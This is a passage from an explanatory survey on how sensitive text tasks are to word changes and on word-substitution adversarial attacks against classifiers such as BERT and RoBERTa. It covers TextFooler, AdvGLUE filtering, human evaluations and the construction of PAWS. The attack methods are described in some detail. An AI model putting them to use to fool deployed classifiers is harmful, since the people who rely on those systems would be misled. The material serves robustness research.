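| Two lists, two or three slots differ | 0 | 2 |

Matching is very sensitive when the lists match and much less sensitive when they don't, so its average sensitivity depends on the mix of inputs. Over all 64 possible pairs of lists, of which only one in eight match, an average of 1.5 single changes flip the answer, compared with 1.875 for the five-cue vote. If half the pairs matched, as in a balanced paraphrase dataset, the average would rise to about 3.4. The sensitivity of a paraphrase dataset should depend on how many of its pairs match and how close the rest are to matching.

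### From bits to words

A bit has only one alternative value, but a word has thousands, and most of them would make no sense in its place. Hahn and colleagues therefore considered plausible replacements only. They let f return a number from −1 (certainly negative, for a review) to +1 (certainly positive) and defined the sensitivity of a set of positions P as a variance:

s(f, x, P) = Var(f(X)), where X is a plausible text that agrees with x everywhere outside P

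If f returns only −1 or +1, and returns −1 for a share q of the plausible texts, the variance is 4q(1 − q). It is 0 if every replacement leaves the label the same, 0.36 if one in ten gives the opposite label, and 1, the maximum, if the labels split evenly.

In one of their examples, a language model replaced one adjective in a film review, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". All ten suggestions were words such as "brilliant" and "charming", which kept the review positive, so the variance was 0. For "funny" in another review, "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the suggestions ranged from "bleak" to "honest", and the variance was 0.58. The surrounding words in the first review made a negative adjective implausible, so the measure did not account for the possibility that someone might insert one.

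Block sensitivity divides the text into non-overlapping parts, adds up their variances, and takes the division that gives the largest total:

bs(f, x) = max over all divisions P₁, …, Pₖ of [ s(f, x, P₁) + … + s(f, x, Pₖ) ]

A text would score 3 if it had three separate parts and replacing any one of them made both labels equally likely. Parts can be longer than a word because meaning often depends on phrases. Replacing all three adjectives in "gorgeous, witty, seductive" could plausibly produce a negative review, even though replacing one of them did not. A task's score is the average of bs(f, x) over its inputs.

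### What averaging classifiers can represent

Many older text classifiers look at each word, or each short run of words, and average the results before deciding. In mathematical form:

f(x) = h(average of the features of every run of k words)

Here each run of words produces a list of numbers, its features, of length at most C. The function h turns the average into a prediction, and L limits how steep it is: if the average moves by some distance, the prediction moves by at most L times that distance. Hahn and colleagues proved that every classifier of this form satisfies

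bs(f, x) ≤ 2L²C²k²

however long the text is. The proof rests on the fact that changing a small part of a text can move an average only a little. If a part makes up a fraction p of the text, its variance is at most 2L²C²k²p². The fractions add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1, which gives the bound. Dividing the text into ten equal parts, for example, limits each part to a hundredth of the bound and all ten together to a tenth.

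The bound covers classifiers that average word vectors or count words or short phrases, and some convolutional networks. With small weights, none of them can represent a task in which changing any one of many small parts of a text can reverse its label. Larger weights loosen the bound, so it does not rule out representing such a task with large enough weights.

The simplest classifiers give each entry a score, add the scores, and answer "match" if the total passes a threshold. No choice of scores lets them do the matching task. With one slot per list, the pairs 00 and 11 match, while 01 and 10 do not. The two matching pairs together contain the same entries as the two non-matching pairs, so their combined totals are equal. A classifier of this kind therefore can't put both matching pairs above the threshold and both non-matching pairs below it. It can compute the five-cue vote, however, because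 that vote is a sum with a threshold.

### Estimates for 15 tasks

To estimate block sensitivity on real data, Hahn and colleagues used the language model XLNet to generate ten plausible replacements for each part of a text. For most tasks, they labeled the altered texts with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, after fine-tuning it on the task. They used at least 150 examples per task, except in two small syntax tests, where they used every example.

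Even a 20-word sentence has over a million possible subsets of words, so the search covered only runs of up to eight adjacent tokens and combinations of seven larger segments. The estimates are therefore lower bounds. On 20 short film reviews, the restricted search gave an average score of 1.35, compared with 1.59 for a search of every subset, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95. Replacing XLNet with a second language model gave similar estimates across the tasks, with a correlation of 0.87.

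The 15 tasks included four simple text classification datasets, covering film reviews, customer reviews, opinion polarity and whether a sentence is subjective. Most of their inputs scored below 3. In GLUE, the averages varied widely. SST-2, QQP and a sentence similarity task had averages close to those of the simple classification datasets. The highest averages were for MRPC, RTE (deciding whether one text follows from another) and the Winograd schema challenge (deciding what a pronoun refers to).

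| Task in the hypothesis | Nearest data in the study | Estimated block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | SST-2, film reviews, customer reviews | low |
| Topic classification | none | not measured |
| Paraphrase detection | QQP | low, close to SST-2 |
| Paraphrase detection | MRPC | among the three highest |
| Extractive question answering | QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question | higher than SST-2 |

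In an RTE example with the same structure as the matching lists, the premise is that Apple executives attacked Steve Jobs, who then resigned from the company, and the conclusion is that Jobs worked for Apple. The models found five parts where a change could break the inference, two in the premise and three in the conclusion. Replacing "Steve Jobs" with "Chris Cook" in the premise was enough, as was replacing "Apple" with "Google" in the conclusion.

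Film reviews are more like the vote. "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" had a sensitivity score of 0.93 and one sensitive part. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", which mixes praise with negative words, had a score of 1.88 and three sensitive parts. Across 445 reviews from SST-2, sensitivity was higher when people had given a review's phrases conflicting sentiment labels. After accounting for this conflict, the researchers detected no effect of review length on sensitivity.

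Differences in text length could still have distorted the comparison between tasks, because a longer text can be divided into more parts. Sensitivity did keep rising with length in GLUE as a whole, but it levelled off in the simple classification tasks, so long reviews are not simply more sensitive than short ones.

The hypothesis does not easily explain the result for QQP. If needing to compare two texts were enough to make a task sensitive, QQP and MRPC should both have scored high. One possible explanation is that QQP has a smaller share of matching pairs, just over a third compared with about two-thirds in MRPC, and matching pairs are the sensitive ones in the toy case. Another is that many QQP pairs may be easy to classify from simple clues. Hahn and colleagues expected such clues to lower a dataset's sensitivity because a simple classifier can use them to predict the label. They did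 not test either explanation on QQP, but both are reasons to treat sensitivity as a property of a dataset rather than of paraphrase detection in general.

### Checking the estimates with people

Because RoBERTa supplied the labels, a high score could have reflected its errors on the altered texts rather than changes in the correct answers. Hahn and colleagues tested this on 60 reviews from SST-2 and 30 items from RTE. Two or three people labelled each altered text or marked it as making no sense. They marked 11% to 18% of texts this way, depending on the task and on whether XLNet had been fine-tuned.

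Replacing RoBERTa's labels with human ones changed the scores only moderately. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 on SST-2 and 0.91 on RTE. Human labels gave somewhat lower scores on RTE, so RoBERTa's labels had probably inflated the estimate of RTE's sensitivity a little, but the gap between the tasks remained.

In a second experiment, 30 people edited the texts themselves. They looked for as many separate places as possible in each text where changing the wording would reverse the label, and earned a bonus for each one after the first. They found more on RTE than on SST-2, even though they could edit only the premise on RTE. They also tended to make more edits to texts with higher estimated sensitivity.

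These experiments support the estimates for sentiment and inference, but neither included QQP or MRPC, so the evidence for a difference between the two paraphrase datasets comes only from models. This matters because the method requires a model that can do the task. When the researchers used an older network that performed at chance on RTE, the estimated sensitivity was about 0.5 for every input.

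### From sensitive tasks to fragile models

A sensitive task does not necessarily produce a fragile model. Block sensitivity concerns edits that change the label, while most attacks use edits that are supposed to preserve it. For example, a program that correctly compares the two toy lists changes its answer after any of six edits to a matching pair, and each new answer is right. Hahn and colleagues also distinguish sensitivity from adversarial brittleness, which is a model's tendency to change its answer when the true label has not changed.

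Sensitivity could still matter for robustness in two ways. In a sensitive task, a poorly chosen synonym is more likely to change the correct answer, so an attack may appear to succeed when the model has responded correctly. A sensitive task also has more edits that should change the model's answer, so there are more chances for undersensitivity, where the model wrongly keeps its original answer. Neither effect implies that a model will be oversensitive to edits that preserve the label.

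The measure also gives little weight to rare replacements, though an attacker may need only one. If one replacement in 50 reverses the label, the variance is only 0.08, but an attack that tries all 50 will find it. Block sensitivity compares texts of the same length and draws replacements from ordinary language, so it doesn't cover typos or the extra sentences that Jia and Liang added to SQuAD passages.

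Comparing SST-2 with QQP is a rough test of whether sensitivity determines how much attacks hurt models, because the two datasets have similar estimated average block sensitivity. If it did, attacks should hurt models about equally on both. But Asante and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 models lost about 40 points more on QQP, while Xu and colleagues' combined attack succeeded far more often on SST-2. Average block sensitivity does not explain these gaps.

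Sensitivity did predict how well simple models learned a task. Hahn and colleagues measured how much each model reduced errors compared with always guessing the most common label. Across tasks, the correlation between sensitivity and this reduction was −0.71 for a classifier that averages word vectors and −0.82 for an LSTM, an older network that reads a text one word at a time. For RoBERTa it was −0.05, no detectable association. Pretraining on large amounts of text apparently removed most of the disadvantage of sensitive tasks, at least on unaltered inputs.

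Within SST-2, however, RoBERTa made more mistakes on the more sensitive reviews. Sensitivity may therefore help identify difficult inputs within a task even where it can't rank tasks by difficulty. The study measured accuracy on ordinary text and did not attack any of the models.

No direct estimate exists for extractive question answering. The study covered tasks whose output is a label, and QNLI, its nearest equivalent, asks only whether a sentence contains the answer, whereas extractive question answering requires a model to choose one span among thousands. One could treat every possible start and end position as a class, but the result might depend on how the span is recorded. In the study's parsing tasks, identifying the type of grammatical link between two words had low sensitivity, while stating how many positions apart they were had higher sensitivity. Intervening words can change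 the distance without changing the link. Recording a span by its position in the passage could cause the same problem, since the position may change when the answer does not.

### The pull towards less sensitive functions

Neural networks might also learn functions that are less sensitive than the task requires. Such a model would tend to keep its answer after an edit that should change it, an error called undersensitivity. Hahn and colleagues found signs of a tendency toward low sensitivity in LSTMs. Networks with random weights computed functions that were less sensitive than randomly chosen Boolean functions. In training, LSTMs quickly learned functions of low sensitivity, but did little better than chance on highly sensitive ones even after 100,000 steps.

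Transformers, the kind of network behind BERT and most current language models, tend to learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs do, but the clearest evidence for this comes from artificial data. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, trained transformers and LSTMs on 40-bit strings with random labels until they made no errors. The transformers learned less sensitive functions. They also struggled to learn the parity of all 40 bits, which LSTMs learned easily, yet they learned the parity of four chosen bits even when some of the training labels were wrong. But on the sentiment datasets SST and IMDB, transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs did.

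Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, tiny random changes to its weights will greatly change its answers. Such solutions occupy a very small region in the space of possible weights, so training is unlikely to find them or stay there. The problem grows with input length for parity, but the proof implies no such difficulty for majority, whose average sensitivity grows only with the square root of the length.

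In one experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and had them label the rest. The transformers learned simpler functions that were less sensitive than the true ones, and the difference was larger with fewer training examples. Hahn and Rofin caution that this bias toward low sensitivity does not always help in practice. Their theory suggests that transformers generalise well to the extent that real data has limited sensitivity.

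A transformer can avoid this difficulty by working in steps. If it writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, it only has to combine one new bit with the previous result each time. Similarly, a model can compare the two toy lists one slot at a time and record whether they still match, so each step depends on only three bits. Language models that write out their reasoning could in principle compare sentences this way, although the proof concerns encoder models such as BERT.

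Average sensitivity doesn't show how sensitivity is distributed over inputs. Kövér and colleagues proved that this distribution matters: transformers can't learn a function for arbitrarily long inputs if too few of those inputs have zero sensitivity. This rules out parity, but also returning the first bit, which has an average sensitivity of only 1. However, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers to return a single chosen bit from strings of up to 700 bits, with almost perfect results, so a limit for arbitrarily long inputs may matter little for texts of ordinary length.

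The matching task easily passes this test. Half of the pairs of three-slot lists have zero sensitivity, and with ten slots the share is about 99%. The greater danger is that a model learns to always answer "no match". With ten slots, that rule is correct for all but one in 1,024 random pairs, and it has zero sensitivity. A model would learn that the rule is wrong only from training data with plenty of matching and nearly matching pairs.

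Low sensitivity does protect a model against random noise. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, give a simple bound for inputs in which each bit has a probability p of being flipped:

error on noisy inputs ≤ error on clean inputs + p × average sensitivity of the learned function

At p = 0.02, noise can add at most 3.75 percentage points to the average error of a model that has learned the five-cue vote, but the effect varies widely between inputs. The same noise would overturn a unanimous vote in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, but would make two matching three-slot lists differ about 11% of the time. The correct answer is still the one for the original bits, so a model is marked wrong if it answers that the lists no longer match.

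Noise during training can make a model less sensitive to changes in its input than it should be. When Peters and colleagues trained transformers on noisy inputs, the models recovered some regular functions, including majority votes among an odd number of bits. They usually failed to recover randomly chosen functions, especially when a less sensitive function predicted the noisy data better than the true one. They did almost as well as possible on noisy inputs but gave wrong answers on clean ones. If this also happens with language, training on carelessly altered sentence pairs could teach a model to ignore differences that matter.

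In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on the paraphrase datasets MRPC and QQP by adding random noise to the vector that represents one token and checking whether the model's answer changed. With a transformer trained from scratch, the answer changed for 0.2% of tokens on MRPC and 3% on QQP, compared with 15% and 9% for an LSTM. The transformer was less sensitive on MRPC than on QQP, although Hahn and colleagues had estimated that MRPC was the more sensitive task.

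These results can both be right, because one measures how often the correct answer changes and the other measures how often a particular model's output changes. Together, they suggest that the transformer may have missed real differences between sentences in MRPC, but the experiment can't confirm this because the noise doesn't correspond to any specific change of wording. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that less sensitive models handled corrupted inputs better, but they tested this only on images.

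The bias doesn't rule out strong reactions to single words in transformers. *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (2024) is a mathematical study of attention, the component that lets a transformer relate words to one another. In attention layers with random weights, changing one word could have a large effect on the output, however long the text was. In a comparable model without attention, a large effect required changing a fixed share of the words.

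Even when average sensitivity is low, a few words can have most of the influence. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) measured how much each token in 256-token texts influenced GPT-2, RoBERTa and Google's open model Gemma. Every token had some effect, but only five to ten stood out, and the first and last were consistently the most influential. An attack such as TextFooler, which ranks words by influence before replacing any, can exploit this concentration even in a model that would withstand most random changes.

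## Edits that change the correct answer

TextFooler and similar attacks check meaning only by comparing vectors, so some of their edits change the correct answer by accident. The original label is then wrong, and a model that gives the new correct answer is counted as fooled. If this happens more often in some tasks than in others, models can appear less robust on those tasks even when they are not.

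### One swap in three tasks

Suppose an attack replaces "purchase" with "rent" in this invented review:

> I came in to purchase a phone, and the staff could not have been kinder.

The review is still positive, so a classifier that now labels it negative has made a mistake.

The questions "Where can I purchase a phone in Lisbon?" and "Where can I buy a phone in Lisbon?" are duplicates. Replacing "buy" with "borrow" changes what the second question asks for, so they are no longer duplicates. If the attack is still scored against the original label, a model that correctly switches to "not duplicate" is counted as fooled, while an undersensitive model that keeps answering "duplicate" is counted as having withstood the attack.

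In question answering, a passage might state that visitors can purchase a phone at the airport and rent one at the station. If the attack changes "Where can visitors purchase a phone?" to "Where can visitors rent a phone?", the correct answer changes from the airport to the station. Here too, a model that gives the new correct answer is marked wrong.

Attacks can change the correct label in sentiment tasks too, because some words in a review decide its label, and an attack that ranks words by influence starts with those. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that attacks would be trivial if they could replace "amazing" with "awful", or change a number in a passage when the question asks for the year of an event. Real attacks sometimes come close to this. In an example from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, TextFooler turned a "riveting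 and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would agree with the new label.

Tasks differ in how many words can change the correct answer when edited. In a review, it is mostly the opinion words, while in a pair of duplicate questions it is almost any content word, as in the toy matching lists.

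### How often the replacements are synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a synonym of "recommend" in the right sense, while "urge" belongs to a different sense. PWWS does not distinguish between senses. In 4,140 attacked AG News items, it replaced 26,600 words. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense.

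TextFooler's source of synonyms is no better by this standard. Among the 30 words nearest to each original word in its table of word vectors, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and about one in another sense. About 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms, or other forms of the original word. These counts understate how many good synonyms there are, because WordNet omits many near-synonyms and a program had to guess each word's sense. They also include candidates that TextFooler's filters would later remove.

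A poor synonym doesn't always change the label. A report on interest rates still belongs under Business if "urge" replaces "recommend". *LBA* (2026), which presents a new word-level attack, used GPT-4o to score how well attacked texts kept their original meaning. The scores were 61–66% for five attacks on film reviews, but 76–82% for three of the same attacks on AG News. The news texts scored much lower for fluency, though, at 10–14% against 28–38% for the reviews. Clumsy edits may therefore be less likely to change the correct topic label than the correct sentiment label.

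### How AdvGLUE filtered its attacks

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to build a test set free of such errors. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, covers SST-2, QQP and three tasks about the relation between two texts (MNLI, RTE and QNLI). It doesn't include topic classification or extractive question answering, though QNLI is the nearest substitute for the latter.

The benchmark draws on 14 attack methods. Five alter words or characters, including TextFooler, the typo-based TextBugger, and BERT-ATTACK, which uses BERT to generate replacements. Another five reword whole sentences or add distracting text such as web links. The last four supply examples that people wrote or designed by hand.

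Eight of the automatic methods altered ordinary GLUE items to attack three models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. The altered texts then went through three filters. Each text was made against one model but had to fool all three. It also had to stay close to the original, which for word-level attacks meant changing at most 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text. To qualify, they had to label at least 85% of 20 practice items correctly. Wang and colleagues kept a text only if at least four of the five workers agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

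| Average over the eight attacks | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success before filtering | 63.5% | 42.3% | 64.3% |
| Attack success after filtering | 6.5% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Filter rate | 85.8% | 96.1% | 94.9% |

Attacks succeeded about 1.5 times as often on sentiment as on paraphrase detection before filtering, and more than 3 times as often after. The difference in filter rates is somewhat inflated because the AdvFever attack succeeded on fewer than 1% of items in either dataset but counts as much as the other attacks in the average. Without it, the filter rates are 89.5% for SST-2 and 95.6% for QQP.

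According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the examples are lost because their meanings changed or annotators were misled, but the paper's own breakdown for the five word-level attacks differs. The first five columns of figures below are percentages of all successful attacks, and the last is calculated from them.

| Dataset | Failed to fool all three models | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed | Label had changed | Kept | Changed labels among items with agreement |
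|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 27% |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 49% |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 38% |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 47% |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 38% |

Automatic filters discarded 78% of the successful attacks on SST-2 and 85% of those on QQP before any person saw the text, while human judgement accounted for only another 12% and 10%. An edit that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may well preserve the meaning, so failure to transfer doesn't show that an edit is bad. The filter rates of 85.8% and 96.1% therefore can't be used to estimate how many attacks were invalid.

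The last column is more useful. Among the examples where at least four annotators agreed on a label, that label differed from the original for 27% of SST-2 texts and 49% of QQP pairs. All four tasks that compare two texts had a higher share than SST-2, the sentiment task. QQP's share also exceeded SST-2's for each of the five attacks, including TextBugger's typos (24% versus 5%), TextFooler (52% versus 37%) and BERT-ATTACK (73% versus 27%).

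Wang and colleagues required closer synonyms from TextFooler on sentiment than on the other tasks, with a minimum similarity of 0.8 instead of 0.7, which may explain part of the difference between tasks in its share of invalid edits. They report no such difference in settings for the other four attacks. Edits also had to fool three models to reach the annotators, which favours invalid edits because any competent model should change its answer when the correct answer changes. Invalid edits may therefore be rarer among all successful attacks than among those the annotators saw.

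On every task, disagreement about the correct label was a bigger problem than edits that people agreed had changed it. A text without a clear correct answer can't be used to show that a model is wrong. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, fell from 0.74 on ordinary SST-2 items to 0.26 on attacked ones, and from 0.69 to 0.30 on QQP. Among the attacked texts, it was lowest on QNLI, at 0.11, where people could hardly agree whether an altered sentence still answered an altered question.

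Some published examples still have the wrong label. In one QQP pair, the first question is "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?". An attack changed the other from "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" to "You can learn MMA at 24?". The two questions now mean the same thing, but the label is still "not equivalent", so a model that answers "equivalent" is marked wrong.

### Scores on the finished test set

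The finished test set has 1,420 items for SST-2, 422 for QQP and 968 for QNLI. The table gives the accuracy of six models, all from 2021 or earlier, on ordinary GLUE items and on AdvGLUE.

| Model | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.2 to 33.0 | 90.7 to 37.9 | 91.9 to 39.8 |
| RoBERTa | 96.0 to 58.5 | 92.0 to 57.1 | 94.1 to 52.5 |
| ELECTRA | 97.1 to 58.6 | 92.6 to 61.4 | 95.2 to 57.5 |
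| T5 | 95.5 to 60.6 | 90.8 to 63.0 | 93.8 to 57.6 |
| ALBERT | 95.2 to 66.8 | 92.3 to 56.4 | 95.3 to 63.8 |
| DeBERTa | 96.3 to 57.9 | 92.3 to 60.4 | 94.9 to 57.9 |

RoBERTa and DeBERTa do about as badly on sentiment (SST-2) as on paraphrase detection (QQP). Five of the six models, all but ALBERT, lose more points on SST-2 than on QQP. The QQP results look worse when measured by F1, which falls from 89.4 to 41.8 for RoBERTa and from 89.7 to 48.0 for DeBERTa. Part of that fall occurs because duplicates make up only 30% of the adversarial test set, compared with 37% of the ordinary development set.

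The uneven mix also makes the QQP accuracies less impressive than they look. Always answering "not duplicate" would score 70%, higher than any of the six models. On SST-2, always answering "positive" would score 58%, about the same as RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

The order of the tasks also depends on training. SMART and FreeLB are both training methods for improving robustness, but RoBERTa scored 50.9 on SST-2 and 64.2 on QQP with SMART, and 61.7 and 42.2 with FreeLB.

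We can learn little about the tasks from these scores because Wang and colleagues kept only the automatically generated AdvGLUE items that fooled all three models. Models related to BERT and RoBERTa should therefore score badly on these items for any task, even if attacks on that task rarely produce such items. The rate at which attacks produce valid items that fool all three models is more informative about the task. That rate was 6.5% on SST-2 and 2.0% on QQP.

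Even that rate depends on the models attacked, since other models may fail on different items. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the items transfer well, citing ELECTRA's lower average than RoBERTa's across the five tasks. That gap comes mostly from the inference tasks. On SST-2 the two models scored almost the same, and on QQP ELECTRA did better.

The kinds of edit differ between tasks too. Typos make up 36% of the test items in QQP, which contains question pairs, but 14% of those in SST-2, which contains reviews. SST-2 has 320 items with distracting additions such as web links. QQP has none, because the researchers thought these additions might change whether two questions meant the same thing.

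### How people read altered reviews

Several studies have asked people whether attacks preserve meaning, but mainly for sentiment tasks. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, judges rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that an edit kept a review's meaning. TextFooler's edits averaged about 3.3, nearest to "not sure", and an older attack's edits averaged 2.7. The researchers then raised the minimum similarity TextFooler required until judges agreed on average that the meaning was intact, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from 85–93% to 5–14% on three sentiment datasets. On two inference datasets, where nobody rated meaning, it fell from about 95% to 7% and 15%.

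Both kinds of task look similarly robust under the strict limits, although inference compares two texts. Stricter limits also block harmless edits, so the fall in TextFooler's success rate does not mean that some 80% of its successes were invalid. Most of the fall came from the limit on word similarity, and removing that limit alone brought the success rate back to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset.

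Xu and colleagues asked people for the sentiment of altered restaurant and shop reviews without showing them the originals. When the TextFooler attack was set to lower a classifier's accuracy to about 70%, readers gave the original sentiment in 69% of cases, the opposite in 21%, and could not tell in 10%. For unaltered reviews, they gave the expected sentiment 86% of the time. Two other attacks preserved the original sentiment less often than TextFooler did, though each condition had only 50 texts. The researchers concluded that these methods partly "cheat" by reversing the opinion in the review.

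The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), showed 378 people a mixture of original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. Participants gave the original label to 88.8% of the unaltered texts but only 71.9% of the altered ones, and results varied widely between attacks.

| Attack | Given the original label | Suspected of computer alteration |
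|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |

BAE and CLARE, the two worst at preserving the label, use a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding text. A word can fit and still reverse a review's sentiment, as when "dull" replaces "superb". Participants thought CLARE had added grammatical errors to only 16% of texts, the lowest figure for any attack. By contrast, most of TextFooler's texts aroused suspicion, but few lost their label. Naturalness matters if an attacker has to avoid a human reader's suspicion, but an awkward review can still be a fair test of a classifier if its label still holds.

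Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of words changed and whether people still gave the original label. A cap on altered words, such as AdvGLUE's 15%, is therefore a weak safeguard for reviews, where changing one word of opinion may change the correct label.

### Label checks on newer models

In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked labels on a wider range of tasks. They attacked Jev, a model that returns a choice, a probability or a score instead of written text. Two other language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then answered each altered item without seeing the correct answer. An attack passed the check only if both models still gave the original answer.

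The benchmark includes SST-2 but not QQP or SQuAD. Two of its other tasks also require comparing texts. NevIR involves choosing the passage that fits a query, with negation making the difference, and ESCI involves judging how well a product fits a shopping search. MMLU has multiple-choice knowledge questions. The table shows success rates against Jev.

| Dataset | TextFooler, before check | TextFooler, after check | All attacks, before check | All attacks, after check |
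|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 96.9% | 70.4% |
| MMLU | 83.8% | 6.9% | 99.5% | 52.0% |
| ESCI | 52.4% | 2.4% | 52.4% | 14.3% |
| NevIR | 95.9% | 4.1% | 98.0% | 20.4% |

Before the check, TextFooler appeared to succeed three times as often on NevIR as on SST-2. After the check, its success rate on NevIR was a third of its rate on SST-2. Lan and colleagues found the same reversal when they gave the altered texts from all the attacks to five other models. When the tasks were in multiple-choice form, the attacks on every model had a higher raw success rate on NevIR and a higher checked rate on SST-2.

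The columns for all attacks can't be compared directly across tasks, because ESCI and NevIR were not tested with Charmer, a character-level attack that caused most of the damage on SST-2. The TextFooler columns avoid this problem, but their samples are small (98 items for SST-2 and 49 for NevIR). The check also rejects a valid edit if the edit fools either of the outside models. This probably happens more often on hard tasks, so the check may understate how often attacks succeed on NevIR and MMLU.

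Valid attacks on sentiment are still easy to find. In one SST-2 item from the benchmark, changing "god awful" to "god aiful" in a scathing review cut Jev's probability for "negative" from 100% to 12%. For the final benchmark, people reviewed every altered text, and only 141 of 10,093 candidates were kept, though Lan and colleagues also selected for edits that fooled several models.

### How large a gap invalid edits could create

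Suppose an attack appears to succeed on 30% of reviews and 43% of question pairs. If 27% of the successes on reviews and 49% of those on pairs changed the correct answer, as in AdvGLUE, the true success rate would be about 22% on both. Invalid edits could therefore make paraphrase detection look up to 1.4 times as fragile as sentiment classification when the two are equally robust. This estimate is rough because AdvGLUE's percentages come from edits that had already fooled three models.

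Five PromptAttack edits succeeded more often on QQP than on SST-2. Deleting words and rewording each succeeded less than 1.4 times as often on QQP. Typos, added characters and synonyms succeeded about twice as often, although their success rates were all below 9%. The gap between Qwen 2.5's losses on QQP and SST-2 is also too large to be explained by labels changing at the rates found in AdvGLUE.

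In studies that found sentiment more fragile, removing invalid edits would usually widen the ratio, as it did in AdvGLUE. PromptAttack may be an exception because it targets the opposite label.

Invalid edits can't account for the 42-point drop on PAWS-QQP in the same way, because its labels describe the altered pairs, not the originals. The results on QNLI and NevIR suggest that word swaps would also exaggerate fragility in extractive question answering, but neither dataset tests span extraction. Attacks that add a sentence to a passage, such as AddSent, leave the original evidence in place, so changes to the correct answer are less likely to explain the drop in performance.

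## Why paraphrase detection is easy to mislead

A likely cause of the 42-point drop on PAWS-QQP is the word-overlap shortcut: judging that two texts match because they share many words.

### Where the shortcut comes from

Treating identical vocabulary as identical meaning works well on ordinary training data. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found that about 1,000 of the 400,000 pairs in QQP contain exactly the same words, and only 20% of those are non-duplicates. Only about 200 pairs in the whole dataset therefore contradict the shortcut, so training on QQP does little to make a model use word order.

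The paper gives the example of "flights from New York to Florida". Someone could ask for the same thing with "flights to Florida from NYC", but "flights from Florida to New York" reverses the trip. A bag-of-words model sees only which words occur and how often. If no word repeats, the usual similarity score for two such bags is

similarity = shared words / √(words in the first × words in the second)

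The original phrase and the reversed trip share all six words, so they score 6/√36 = 1. The original and its paraphrase share four words, so they score 4/√30 = 0.73. No cut-off can accept the paraphrase and reject the reversed trip, because the reversed trip scores higher.

BERT has access to word order, but after fine-tuning on QQP it still labelled "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" as duplicates.

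### How PAWS was built

To build PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), Zhang and colleagues started from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences and first swapped words within each sentence. A program tagged each word with its part of speech and marked the names of people, places and organisations. The tags formed a template with one slot per word or name. A search then refilled the slots from left to right, using only the sentence's own words and matching each to its tag. In the flights example, "New York" and "Florida" can trade places because both are locations.

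A language model scored the candidates, and the researchers kept the best new sentence only if it was nearly as probable as the original. They also removed almost all swaps that only reordered a list, such as "A and B" to "B and A". About 3% of candidates remained after these steps.

Annotators then read each new sentence without seeing its source and accepted, corrected or rejected it. Of 16,280 Quora sentences, they accepted 10,699, corrected 3,626 and rejected the rest. Five people judged whether each remaining sentence meant the same as its source, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed. The judges split three to two on whether asking why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music means the same as asking it with the centuries swapped, so the researchers excluded that pair.

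Swapping mostly produced non-matches, which made up 67% of the Quora pairs and 88% of the Wikipedia pairs. To add matches, the researchers translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which tends to change the wording or word order but keep the meaning. They kept results that still shared most of their words with the original. Five people judged these pairs too and called 95% of them paraphrases. The researchers also paired swapped sentences with back-translated ones. If a sentence matched its back-translation but not its swapped version, the two versions could not match each other, so the new pair didn't need judging.

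The finished Wikipedia set has 65,401 pairs, of which 44.2% are paraphrases. The Quora set, PAWS-QQP, has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases. It contains no back-translations because the translation systems handled Quora's questions poorly.

### A hard task or a gap in the training data

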